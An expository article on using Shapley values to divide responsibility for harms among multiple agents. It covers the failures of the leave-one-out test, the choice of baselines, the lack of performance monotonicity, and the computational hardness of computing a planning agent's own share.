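# Can an agent compute its own Shapley share of a harm while it plans?

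## The share of a harm, and checking it before acting

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a gain or loss among the agents who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together. Economists use it to split profits, political scientists to measure voting power, and machine-learning researchers to find which inputs drive a model's prediction. It can also divide a harm, giving each agent (a person, a firm, or a program that chooses its own actions) a share. In principle, an agent could calculate its share of the harm a plan would cause and drop the plan if that share were too high. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how many other agents take part and how their actions combine.

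Three men push a car off a cliff. Any two of them could have moved it, but one alone could not. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, use this case to show where the most natural test of responsibility fails. The test is whether the car would have gone over without a given man's push. It would have, because the other two were enough. An agent's leave-one-out contribution is the change in harm when that agent holds back and all the others act as they did. This is 0 for each of the three men, so by this test none of them is responsible for the car going over. Each man's Shapley share is 1/3.

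### Why the simple test fails

A harm is overdetermined if it would still have happened had any single contributor held back. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would not save the fish, and overfishes too. All 100 do this, and the fish die out as each predicted. A definition of blame that is applied to one agent at a time gives each fisherman a figure close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame. A planning agent told to keep its leave-one-out contribution low (the difference its own participation makes to the harm) could therefore join any harm that enough others had already joined.

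The same gap exists when the harm comes from doing nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes a car accident with three victims, who each need a separate helper, and four bystanders, only one of whom helps. The harm is that at least one victim dies. Two more helpers would have prevented it but one more would not, so none of the three idle bystanders could have prevented it alone. The Shapley calculation gives each of those three a share of 1/3 and the one who helped a share of 0.

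Researchers had tried other fixes. Under Parker and colleagues' notion of "contributive" responsibility, an agent is responsible if he belongs to some group whose actions were enough to guarantee the harm but would not have been enough without his. Each man at the cliff is responsible in this sense, since he and one other man make such a group. But the answer is only yes or no, so a man who was one of two necessary pushers gets the same answer as one fisherman in a hundred. An earlier numerical proposal, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's "degree of responsibility", is based on the fewest other changes needed before the agent's own choice makes the difference. At the cliff, one other man must stop pushing first, so each man's degree is 1/2. The three degrees add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of a single harm. In their survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*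 (2021), Baier, Funke and colleagues also object that the degree depends only on the smallest such set of changes and ignores how many sets there are, although an agent who could tip the outcome in many different circumstances is arguably more influential. The Shapley value takes all of those circumstances into account.

### The formula

Number the agents 1 to n. A coalition is any subset of them, including the empty one and the full set. The coalition value v(S) is the harm, or the probability of harm, when the members of S follow the plan and everyone else follows a baseline, which is an assumption about what outsiders do instead (at the cliff, they stand by). An agent's marginal contribution to S is the amount by which v rises when that agent joins S. The Shapley share of agent i, in the form that Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in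 Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use for responsibility, is a weighted sum of these contributions over every coalition that lacks i:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here N is the set of all agents and |S| the number of agents in S. For the first man at the cliff, four coalitions matter:

| Already pushing | Weight | v without man 1 | v with man 1 | Adds to his share |
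|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| man 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| man 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| men 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column sums to 1/3. The bottom row is the leave-one-out test, which uses only the coalition containing everyone else and omits the two rows in which the man makes the difference.

The weights look arbitrary until one lines the agents up in a random order and lets them join one at a time. There are n! orders. In |S|!(n−|S|−1)! of them, exactly the members of S stand ahead of agent i, so the weight of S is the chance that i finds precisely that group in place on arrival. The share is therefore also a plain average over joining orders:

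$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl(v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\bigr)$$

Three men can join in six orders: 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3, 2-3-1, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The car goes over when the second man arrives, whoever he is. An agent whose arrival turns a coalition that does not cause the harm into one that does is pivotal, and man 1 is pivotal in 2-1-3 and 3-1-2, two orders out of six. By the same reasoning a fisherman is pivotal when he comes tenth in the queue, which happens in one order out of every hundred, so his share is 1/100. (That figure takes the bare threshold of ten as the coalition value. Friedenberg and Halpern use a richer one, which discounts a group's blame by what it would have cost the group to coordinate. If no two fishermen speak the same language, there is little blame to divide.)

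### The axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the harm under the full plan minus the harm that would have happened anyway. Symmetry means that two agents who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares. The null player property means that an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0. Additivity means that if one coalition value is the sum of two others, each agent's share under it is the sum of that agent's shares under the two.

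An example from Mu and Najib illustrates efficiency when the harm is a matter of chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib assume that agents outside a coalition do whatever makes the harm least likely, which here means braking. The coalition values are then 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither. The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the probability that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked. The leave-one-out contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, so the leave-one-out test can assign too much blame as well as too little.

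The axioms also provide a quick check on arithmetic. Baier and colleagues consider a vote of seven to four in which any two of the seven could have reversed the result by switching, and they give each of the seven a share of 1/4. These shares sum to 7/4, but efficiency requires a sum of 1. Since symmetry makes the seven shares equal, each must be 1/7, and no enumeration is needed.

Additivity applies to coalition values, not to descriptions of harms. Mu and Najib state that an agent's share of "one harm or the other" equals the sum of its shares of the two, provided that the harms are avoidable and cannot both occur. Their proof assumes that the minimum of a sum is at most the sum of the minima, but it is actually at least that sum. The claim fails when, for example, one agent opens a sluice and another steers the water into the east field. Under Mu and Najib's assumption about outsiders,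 the first agent's share of "a field floods" is 1, since opening the sluice floods some field whatever the other agent does. Its share of "the east field floods" is only 1/2, because the other agent could have steered west, and its share of "the west field floods" is 0. A planner that lists its harms field by field would therefore compute half the responsibility it would compute by listing them together.

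### Dividing, forecasting, choosing

Most work on Shapley shares of responsibility divides blame after the event, when the investigator knows or can reconstruct what each agent did and needs one set of numbers per incident. The "causal backward" responsibility of Baier and colleagues, which gave each idle bystander 1/3, works this way. Their "forward" responsibility is computed from the whole situation before anyone has moved, and gives each of the four bystanders 1/4, since any three of them could save all the victims. This share measures a bystander's power and stays the same whichever plan he adopts, so it cannot help him choose between plans.

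When an agent forecasts what share of a harm a plan might bring, it knows its own intended actions but is unsure of everyone else's. In Parker and colleagues' yes-or-no version, an agent anticipates responsibility for a harm if its plan would make it responsible under some starting state it considers possible and some choice of actions by the others. This definition makes the leave-one-out test useful for planning. A man deciding whether to push must allow for the case in which exactly one other man pushes, because the car would then go over only if he pushed too. If all three men reject every plan that carries this possibility, the car stays on the cliff. Parker and colleagues prove more generally that if every agent, even without communicating, picks a plan for which it anticipates no leave-one-out responsibility, the harm does not occur unless it was inevitable.

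This rule excludes any plan that could make the agent pivotal under some conceivable behaviour of others, however unlikely. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonably likely" would be a more intuitive standard than "possible", but their model contains no probabilities. Since most useful activity carries some remote chance of completing a harm, a designer may prefer a graded rule, under which the agent chooses the best candidate plan whose Shapley share is at or below a limit, say 0.1. Mu and Najib come close to this. They define a logical formula that is true when an agent's share satisfies a given bound, and separately a utility that subtracts a constant times the agent's share from its reward. The subtraction is weaker than a limit, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any share.

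Choosing under a limit requires the most computation of these uses, because the agent must calculate its share for every plan it seriously considers before the time to act has passed. An error at this stage can also result in the agent allowing the harm, whereas an error after the event misdivides blame for a harm that has already happened.

### How the work grows

The formula requires the value of every coalition, and n agents form 2^n coalitions, so each additional agent doubles the count. The last column below assumes a computer that evaluates a million coalitions per second.

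| Agents | Coalitions (2^n) | Joining orders (n!) | Time to evaluate all coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.6 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10^18 | one second |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^64 | 36 years |

A million coalition values per second is optimistic if each one requires a simulation. At one second per simulation, evaluating every coalition of twenty agents would take about twelve days.

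Going through all the coalitions is the most obvious method, but a better one may exist. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input then multiplies the work by four or eight, which faster machines can handle. Because running time is measured against the size of the input, it matters how the situation is described. Baier and colleagues show that one can decide in polynomial time whether a given coalition is responsible, but their input is a tree listing every possible course of events. If each of n agents makes one two-way choice, that tree has 2^n end points. Parker and colleagues describe the same kind of situation far more compactly, using rules for what each action does, and the same question can then fall into a harder complexity class.

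NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, as a finished sudoku is, even if finding one is slow. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. Parker and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan carries anticipated leave-one-out or contributive responsibility is NP-complete. To show that a plan does, it is enough to give a set of actions by the others that would make the agent responsible, but finding that set is hard. Computing the size of the agent's share is a further task.

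#P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of such problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A Shapley share for an all-or-nothing harm is a count of this sort, namely the number of joining orders in which the agent is pivotal, divided by n!. Baier and colleagues accordingly place their responsibility share in #P. Membership only caps the difficulty. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every counting problem in the class, so no fast exact method for it is known or expected; which shares are #P-hard is a matter of separate proofs.

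PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and a machine with that much memory can also solve the counting problems in #P. Mu and Najib show that computing their share needs only polynomial space, because an algorithm can take the coalitions one at a time and keep only a running total. The algorithm still has to go through every coalition, which takes decades with 50 agents.

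When an exact share takes too long to compute, an estimate may be enough. A randomised approximation scheme is an algorithm that uses random choices and lets its user set the accuracy in advance. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 99%, its answer lies within 5% of the true value at least 99% of the time. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and, in the strongest version, also in the inverse of the tolerance. The tolerance is a proportion of the true value (a multiplicative error), which gives a much stronger guarantee for small shares than a fixed margin (an additive error). If an agent's true share is 0.001, an estimate within 5% lies between 0.00095 and 0.00105, but an estimate within 0.01 could be 0 or 0.011, which is eleven times the true share.

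## What a group of agents is counted as causing

A plan specifies what happens if every agent follows it. The Shapley formula also requires the harm in every case where at least one agent doesn't. With n agents there are 2^n − 1 such cases, and none of them will occur if the plan goes ahead. The harm in each case depends on the baseline, which is the assumption about what the remaining agents do instead, so an agent can't compute its share until someone chooses a baseline.

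In the cliff example, it seemed obvious that a man who does not push the car just stands by. The alternative to speeding through a junction is less clear. The driver might brake, swerve or take another road, and his share of the harm depends on which of these the calculation assumes.

### One crash, several baselines

In their snowy junction example, Mu and Najib calculate the two cars' shares, 0.64 and 0.24, by assuming that a car outside the group always brakes. After braking, the first car still slides through with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The value of a group containing only one car is therefore the chance that the other car slides, and the value of the empty group is the chance that both do. Mu and Najib justify this baseline by arguing that the agents would, in retrospect, prefer to have avoided the harm.

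Now suppose outsiders brake only half the time. Mu and Najib do not consider this case, but we can calculate the results from their stopping probabilities. As an outsider, the first car fails to stop with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6, and the second with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

| | Outsiders always brake | Outsiders brake half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value of both cars | 1 | 1 |
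| Value of the first car alone | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value of the second car alone | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value of neither | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| First car's share | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Second car's share | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first car's new share is ½(0.8 − 0.48) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.36, and the second's is ½(0.6 − 0.48) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.16. The first car's share has nearly halved, although the cars, the road and the crash are the same as before. In general, if outsiders brake with probability q, the first car's share is 0.8q − 0.16q². With a share limit of 0.5, the first car would have to reject this plan if its designer set q to 1, but could go ahead if the designer set q below about 0.73.

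A designer might prefer to set the baseline by what each driver usually does. Suppose the first car brakes at a quarter of such junctions and the second always brakes. The value is then 0.6 for the first car alone, 0.8 for the second alone, and 0.48 for neither. The shares are 0.16 for the first car and 0.36 for the second, so the driver with the worse habits now has the smaller share.

Mu and Najib's baseline gives no such discount, because it compares every agent with the best it could have done. But that best depends on which actions the modeller has included. If the cars could also turn back, a car outside the coalition would always do so. Only the two cars together could then cause a crash, so each would have a share of 1/2. The baseline also assumes that agents outside the coalition coordinate perfectly and know exactly what the coalition will do.

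### What a group could have prevented

One can also ask how much harm a group would have prevented by changing course while everyone else carried on as planned. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) takes this approach for agents who share a reward and act over many steps. A group's value is the improvement in expected return if its members switched to their best response, the joint policy that does best against the others' unchanged policies.

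Only Mu and Najib's paper discusses the snowy junction, but the other three papers' definitions are easy to apply to it. Let the return be minus the probability of a crash. If the first car alone changes course and brakes, that probability falls from 1 to 0.2, an improvement of 0.8. The second car alone can improve the return by 0.4, and the two together by 0.88. The first car's share is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.4) = 0.64, as before, and the second's is again 0.24.

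The two definitions give each agent the same share. The harm a group can prevent is the full harm minus the harm that remains when the group does its best to avoid harm and everyone else follows the plan. That remaining harm is Mu and Najib's coalition value for the agents outside the group. Each marginal contribution under one definition is therefore also a marginal contribution under the other, with the joining order reversed, so the averages over all orders are equal.

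Baier and colleagues also ask what a group could have prevented, but they give a group value 1 if it could have ruled the harm out and 0 if it could not. In their "forward" version, the group must have a strategy that rules out the harm whatever the outsiders do. At the junction, the two cars crash 12% of the time even if both brake, so no group has such a strategy and both cars get a share of 0. This is a serious limitation if most harms carry some residual risk, because the forward version would hold nobody responsible for those harms.

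The "causal" version holds fixed both the outsiders' strategies and the chance events that actually occurred. Suppose the grip under each car is settled before either driver acts. If both cars could have stopped, either could have prevented the crash alone, and each gets 1/2. If only one could have stopped, it gets 1, and if neither could, both get 0. Only the first car could have stopped with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and both could have with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The first car's expected share is 0.48 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.64, and the same calculation gives the second car 0.24.

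A "strategic" version instead asks whether the group could have ruled out the harm at some point in the actual course of events, given what its members knew then. Baier and colleagues illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, in which exactly one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has a causal share of 1. But no group smaller than all ten could knowingly have saved the prisoner, so each marksman has a strategic share of 1/10. If all ten intend to fire, each marksman's expected causal share beforehand is also 1/10, because he has one chance in ten of holding the live bullet. A limit of 0.1 on his expected share would therefore let him fire, but the same limit on the largest share he might turn out to have would not.

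The causal version also depends on how others would have reacted. In the accident with three victims and four bystanders, the three who stood idle each had a share of 1/3. Baier and colleagues then suppose that the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had. The third could now have saved everyone by helping, and the only other way was for the second and fourth both to step in. The third bystander's share rises to 2/3 and the other two fall to 1/6 each, although all of them did exactly what they did before. An agent that wants to know its causal share in advance must therefore predict how the others would respond to actions it does not intend to take. (Triantafyllou and colleagues treat uncertainty about other agents' policies as a separate problem.)

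Friedenberg and Halpern make prevention a matter of degree and charge the group for the effort it would have taken. Their value for a group is

$$\max_{\text{alternatives}}\ \delta \cdot \frac{B - \max(\text{extra cost},\,0)}{B}$$

where δ is the amount by which an alternative would have reduced the probability of the harm. The extra cost covers both coordinating the group and carrying out the alternative. B is a parameter that sets how heavily cost counts. If braking and coordination cost nothing, and each car expects the other not to brake, the junction again gives 0.64 and 0.24. If braking costs each car a tenth of B, the values are 0.72 for the first car alone, 0.36 for the second alone and 0.72 for both, since having only the first car brake is now the pair's best alternative. The shares fall to 0.54 and 0.18.

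In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a bill needs four yes votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n. Switching her own vote, she believed, would cost a further 2,000. Pressure from all seven would have cut the probability of failure by 0.453. After deducting the cost, the group's blame is 0.390 (which implies that B is 5,000), and her share of it is 0.073.

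If switching her vote had cost only 500, the group's blame would still be 0.390, because the full committee would do best by applying pressure without her switching. Her share would rise to 0.120, because some smaller groups would do best if she switched. If she believed instead that pressure was weaker, adding 3n points rather than 5n, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but her share would rise slightly, to 0.079.

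These figures rest on the member's own beliefs and costs, which is awkward if the agent computing the share is also the one being judged. Friedenberg and Halpern allow them to be replaced by society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe, which seems right for a drunk driver who was sure he was safe to drive. They also restrict their definition to one action per agent and leave longer plans to future work. A planner could treat a whole plan as one action, but the number of possible plans would multiply with every step.

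### The cost of one coalition value

The baseline that takes the least computation is a fixed routine, such as braking half the time. Everyone's behaviour is then known, so one simulation gives the coalition value if nothing is random. Otherwise, each run shows only whether the harm happened that time, and the computer has to average many runs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most 0.005.

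Under Mu and Najib's definition the computer must also work out the outsiders' best behaviour. Once the coalition's strategies are fixed, the outsiders face a Markov decision process, a model in which one decision-maker chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. Value iteration solves it by working backwards. It finds the least harmful choice in every state with one step left, then uses those results to find the best choice with two steps left, and so on. (Strictly, this allows the outsiders' choices to depend on the time remaining. Mu and Najib's definition lets them depend only on the current state, so the method can return a lower harm than the definition does.)

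Mu and Najib show that this takes time polynomial in the size of the input game, which lists an outcome for every combination of actions. Ten outsiders with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state, so the guarantee is useful for a handful of outsiders but much less useful for many.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve the same kind of problem for each group and report how long it took on a laptop. An exact Shapley calculation took about 0.45 seconds for two agents in a world of 64 states and about 2 seconds for four agents in a world of 66. The calculations covered four and sixteen groups respectively, so each group's value took a little over a tenth of a second. They consider scaling to more agents and richer worlds one of the most important open problems for their approach.

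The polynomial-time check of Baier and colleagues treats the coalition and everyone else as two opponents in a game, and it needs the full game tree as input. Friedenberg and Halpern give no algorithm. They say that working out the costs and effects of every way a group might coordinate seems quite difficult in general. They instead attach a cost directly to each result that coordination might produce, but someone still has to supply the list of results and their costs.

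| Definition | What decides a group's value | Work for one value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine for outsiders | Harm when the group follows the plan and outsiders follow the routine | One simulation, or many if chance is involved |
| Mu and Najib | Harm when the group follows the plan and outsiders minimise it | One Markov decision process |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Improvement if the group switches to its best response | One Markov decision process |
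| Baier and colleagues | Whether the group could have ruled the harm out | One two-player game on the tree (for the strategic version, one per point along the actual course of events) |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | Largest reduction in harm, discounted for cost | A search through all feasible alternatives |

### Less blame for more harm

A planner that minimises its share will behave well only if the share goes down when its conduct improves. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this property performance monotonicity. It requires that, with the other agents' policies fixed, an agent never receives more blame for adopting a policy whose outcome is as good or better. They find that the Shapley value lacks this property.

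A made-up case shows how this can happen. A lorry carrying chemicals can cross a valley by an old bridge or through a tunnel. On the bridge it spills its load with probability 0.5, whatever anyone else does. In the tunnel it will meet a reckless driver and spill its load with probability 0.6, but that probability would be 0 if the driver were careful. The bridge is the less harmful route, but under Mu and Najib's baseline the lorry gets a much smaller share if it takes the tunnel.

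| | Lorry plans to take the bridge | Lorry plans to take the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Value of both drivers | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value of the lorry alone (the other driver is careful) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value of the other driver alone (the lorry takes the safer route) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of neither | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry's share | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Other driver's share | 0.25 | 0.55 |

This follows from the formula, in which an agent's share is the average harm over cases where it follows its plan, minus the average harm over cases where it does not. The second average is the same whatever the agent plans, so the agent minimises its share by minimising the first. Only one case in the first average will actually happen, the one where all the other agents also follow their plans, and its weight is 1/n for n agents. With two agents, half the weight goes to the case where the driver is careful. With ten, the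 actual outcome would get only a tenth of the weight.

Triantafyllou and colleagues showed the same failure in a simulated gridworld, where two agents steer one figure across 64 cells towards a goal. The first agent chooses the moves, sometimes using a policy that underestimates the penalty for dangerous cells. The second can override any move, for a small penalty, and replace it with the move that would be best for a single agent. It decides when to intervene by optimising against a model of the first agent, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. The second agent does best when the model is correct, so a performance-monotonic method would assign it the least blame in that case, but its Shapley blame was lowest when the model was wrong.

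A different formula for dividing blame would not remove the problem entirely. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property. For example, two workers each have a valve, and both valves must be closed to prevent a leak. If neither worker closes his valve, symmetry and efficiency give each of them half the blame. If only the first closes his, he could have done nothing more to prevent the leak, so the null player property gives him none of the blame and efficiency gives the second worker all of it. But the leak is the same either way, so performance monotonicity requires the first worker's blame to be the same in both cases.

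The Shapley value arguably gives the better answer here, since only the second worker failed to do his part. The impossibility result depends partly on requiring equal blame for equal outcomes, which a critic could reasonably reject. But that defence of the Shapley value does not extend to the lorry case, where the lorry's share falls as the actual harm rises.

The leave-one-out contribution is performance-monotonic if one measures it against the best the agent could have done. With the others' behaviour fixed, that best outcome is also fixed, so less harm always means less blame. The lorry would get 0 for the bridge and 0.1 for the tunnel. But this measure has the same drawback as in the cliff example. In a second experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, four agents move through a graph and lose reward unless enough of them choose a particular action. When at least two agents had to change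 course together to improve the outcome, every agent's leave-one-out blame was zero. When any one of them could have improved it alone, each agent's blame equalled the whole loss. The Shapley shares always added up to exactly the loss.

The paper's own compromise, "average participation", takes the harm each group could have prevented, divides it equally among the group's members, leaving out any agent who makes no difference to any group, and then averages over all non-empty groups. It is performance-monotonic as long as the change of policy does not alter which agents make a difference to at least one group. In the lorry example, it gives 0.083 for the bridge and 0.133 for the tunnel, which is the right order. But it assigns less blame in total than the avoidable harm. For the bridge, the two drivers' figures add up to 0.167, while the avoidable harm is 0.5.

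Even an exact share is therefore a poor thing for a planner to minimise on its own. The lorry would calculate correctly, choose the tunnel and cause more spills. A share limit of 0.1 would have the same effect, even if the lorry chose the least harmful permitted plan, because the limit rules out the bridge and allows the tunnel. The designer could instead penalise the harm itself as well as the share. Mu and Najib's utility function, which they use to find equilibria among agents who all weigh their shares, allows this if the reward includes a penalty for the harm. The tunnel adds 0.1 to the probability of a spill and takes 0.2 off the lorry's share, so the lorry will choose the bridge only if the penalty for a unit of harm is more than twice the penalty for a unit of share.

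## Why the exact share is hard to compute

Even if a designer has settled on a baseline and a computer can look up any coalition value instantly, the formula still averages over 2^n coalitions. Sometimes there is a shortcut. The 100 fishermen, for example, are interchangeable, so each must have a share of 1/100. When agents contribute unequal amounts, nobody knows a general shortcut, and there is good reason to think that none exists. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (1994) that computing Shapley shares is #P-complete for weighted voting, where a group wins if its votes reach a quota. A harm that occurs once combined releases reach a threshold has the same form.

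### Reading a count off a share

Five factories plan to release 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1 units of a chemical into a river, and the fish die if the total reaches 12. A factory outside the coalition releases nothing. The fifth factory is pivotal only if the factories ahead of it have released exactly 11 units, because with fewer its single unit leaves the total below 12, and with more the fish are already dead.

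The other four factories form 16 coalitions, two of which total 11 (4 + 7 and 5 + 6). Each allows 2! × 2! = 4 orders, with two factories before the fifth and two after it. The fifth factory is therefore pivotal in 8 of the 120 orders, so its share is 1/15.

Someone who knows the share can also work backwards to find how many subsets of 4, 5, 6 and 7 add up to 11. Suppose they are told only that the share is 1/15 and that every coalition totalling 11 has two members. Each such coalition adds 4/120 = 1/30 to the share, so there must be two of them.

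Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Take any m whole-number releases and any target T, add one agent that releases 1 unit, and set the threshold at T + 1. The added agent is pivotal exactly when those ahead of it total T. If every coalition with that total has k members, then

$$\text{number of coalitions totalling } T = \text{share} \times \frac{(m+1)!}{k!\,(m-k)!}$$

A fast method for computing shares would therefore also give a fast way to count the subsets of a list that add up to a given total. That counting problem is #P-hard. A standard starting point for showing this is the counting knapsack problem, which is to count the subsets of a list that total at most d. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this problem. Adding the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the list, until they can make up any shortfall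 from 0 to d, turns "at most" into "exactly". Each shortfall has only one binary expansion, so each subset of the original list totalling at most d extends to exactly one subset of the new list totalling d.

### Solutions of different sizes

The formula above assumes that all the coalitions totalling T are the same size. Without that assumption, the share does not determine the count. In the table, as before, the last agent releases 1 unit and the threshold is 12.

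| Releases of the other four | Coalitions totalling 11 | Last agent's share | Share after adding one agent that releases 12 | Share after adding two such agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 3, 3 | three, with two members each | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/35 |
| 11, 2, 4, 5 | two, with one member and three members | 1/10 | 1/20 | 13/420 |

The last agent's share is 1/10 in both rows, although one list has three solutions and the other has two. Each coalition of two adds 1/30 to the share, and each coalition of one or three adds 1/20, so the three solutions in one list add up to 3/30 and the two in the other add up to 2/20, which are both 1/10.

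One remedy is to rewrite the list so that all its solutions have the same number of members. Each number gets a partner, and each pair gets a digit of its own. The list 11, 2, 4, 5 becomes 111 and 100, 1002 and 1000, 10004 and 10000, 100005 and 100000, with a target of 111111. To get a 1 in each of the four leading places, a coalition must take exactly one number from each pair, so every solution has four members. Taking 111 means using the original 11, and taking 100 means leaving it out. There are still two solutions, and each now adds 4!4!/9! = 1/630 to the last agent's share, for a total of 1/315. Rewriting 8, 3, 3, 3 the same way gives a share of 3/630 = 1/210, so the two lists now give different shares. This completes the proof for threshold harms, because the rewritten list is only moderately longer than the original and the number of solutions can be calculated from a single share.

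The other remedy, interpolation, leaves the original numbers alone and computes the same agent's share in several slightly different situations. Let s_k be the unknown number of solutions with k members. Now add j agents that each release enough to reach the threshold alone. If any of them comes before the last agent, the harm has already happened, so the last agent is pivotal only when they all come later. Its share becomes

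$$\text{share}_j = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \frac{k!\,(m+j-k)!}{(m+j+1)!}\; s_k$$

Each value of j gives one linear equation in the unknowns s_0 to s_m. One extra equation may not be enough, since the two lists in the last two columns of the table still tie when j = 1 and differ only when j = 2. Using every j from 0 to m gives as many equations as unknowns, and they always have exactly one solution. After some rearranging, the coefficients form a grid whose entry in row i and column j is (i + j)!. As Aziz and de Keijzer (2013) note in *Shapley Meets Shapley*, the determinant of this grid is the product of the squares of 0!, 1!, 2!, ..., m!, which is never zero. Ordinary elimination recovers every s_k, and their sum is the count.

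Padding is simpler, but it works only for harms that involve numerical amounts. Most of the later hardness proofs use interpolation, which also works without them.

### Wanting only one's own share

A planner under a share limit needs to compute only its own share of the harm. This reduces the work by at most a factor of n compared with computing every agent's share. Both proofs above use only one named agent's share, so a fast method for computing that share would already solve the counting problem.

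The difficulty also affects major contributors. Suppose the fifth factory, the named agent, releases 12 units instead of 1. It is then pivotal whenever those ahead of it total 11 or less. That holds for the empty coalition, all four single factories and four of the six pairs, so its share is 1/5 + 4/20 + 4/30 = 8/15. The share now encodes the number of coalitions totalling *at most* 11. Finding that number is the counting knapsack problem, and the same interpolation recovers the count.

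Standke and colleagues prove that the share is hard to compute in a closely related case, which they call the knapsack game. A coalition has value 1 if it contains one special player and the other members' weights, written in binary, total at most d. For example, suppose a house burns down if an arsonist lights the fire and the neighbours throw at most d litres of water on it in total. The arsonist is pivotal when the neighbours ahead of him in the ordering throw at most d litres, so his share encodes the same count. The extra players in the proof correspond to neighbours who each bring more than d litres.

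### Above zero, above a limit, or exact

Even finding out whether a share is above zero can be hard. A very cautious designer might forbid any positive share, and the agent would then need to answer only that yes-or-no question, not compute the exact number. For the factory releasing 1 unit, this means finding out whether any subset of the other releases totals exactly 11. Aziz and de Keijzer report that the question is NP-complete for weighted voting.

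Finding out whether the share is above zero may also be a waste of effort. Suppose there are 50 other factories and only one coalition of them has the required total, and it has 25 members. The last factory's share is then 1/51 divided by the number of ways to choose 25 from 50, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Few designers would want to forbid a useful plan because of a share that small.

For other harms, it is easy to tell whether a share is above zero but hard to compute it exactly. Aziz and de Keijzer study matching games, in which the players are points in a network and a coalition's value is the largest number of pairs it can form along the network's links, with each player in at most one pair. Suppose every smuggling run needs two people who trust each other, nobody can go on more than one run, and the harm is the number of runs. If Ben trusts Ann and Carl, but Ann and Carl do not trust each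 other, the three can make only one run. Ben's share is 2/3, and Ann and Carl have 1/6 each. A smuggler's share is above zero if he trusts at least one other person, which an agent can check in a single pass through the list of links.

Yet computing the exact share is #P-complete, even when every link counts equally. Suppose a newcomer joins whom everyone trusts. He makes another run possible exactly when someone in the group ahead of him is left without a partner, so his share is a weighted count of the groups that cannot pair off completely. Checking whether a given group can pair off completely is quick, but Charles Colbourn and colleagues proved in the 1990s that counting the groups that can is #P-complete. These groups come in different sizes, so Aziz and de Keijzer attach a chain of further people to the newcomer, one at a time, and interpolate from the share of the last person in the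 chain.

For an all-or-nothing harm, a fast way to compare an agent's share with *every* limit would also give the exact share. The share is a whole number of orders divided by n!, so repeated halving can find it, by checking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. This takes at most seven comparisons for five agents and 215 for fifty. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, so the method is fast if each comparison is fast.

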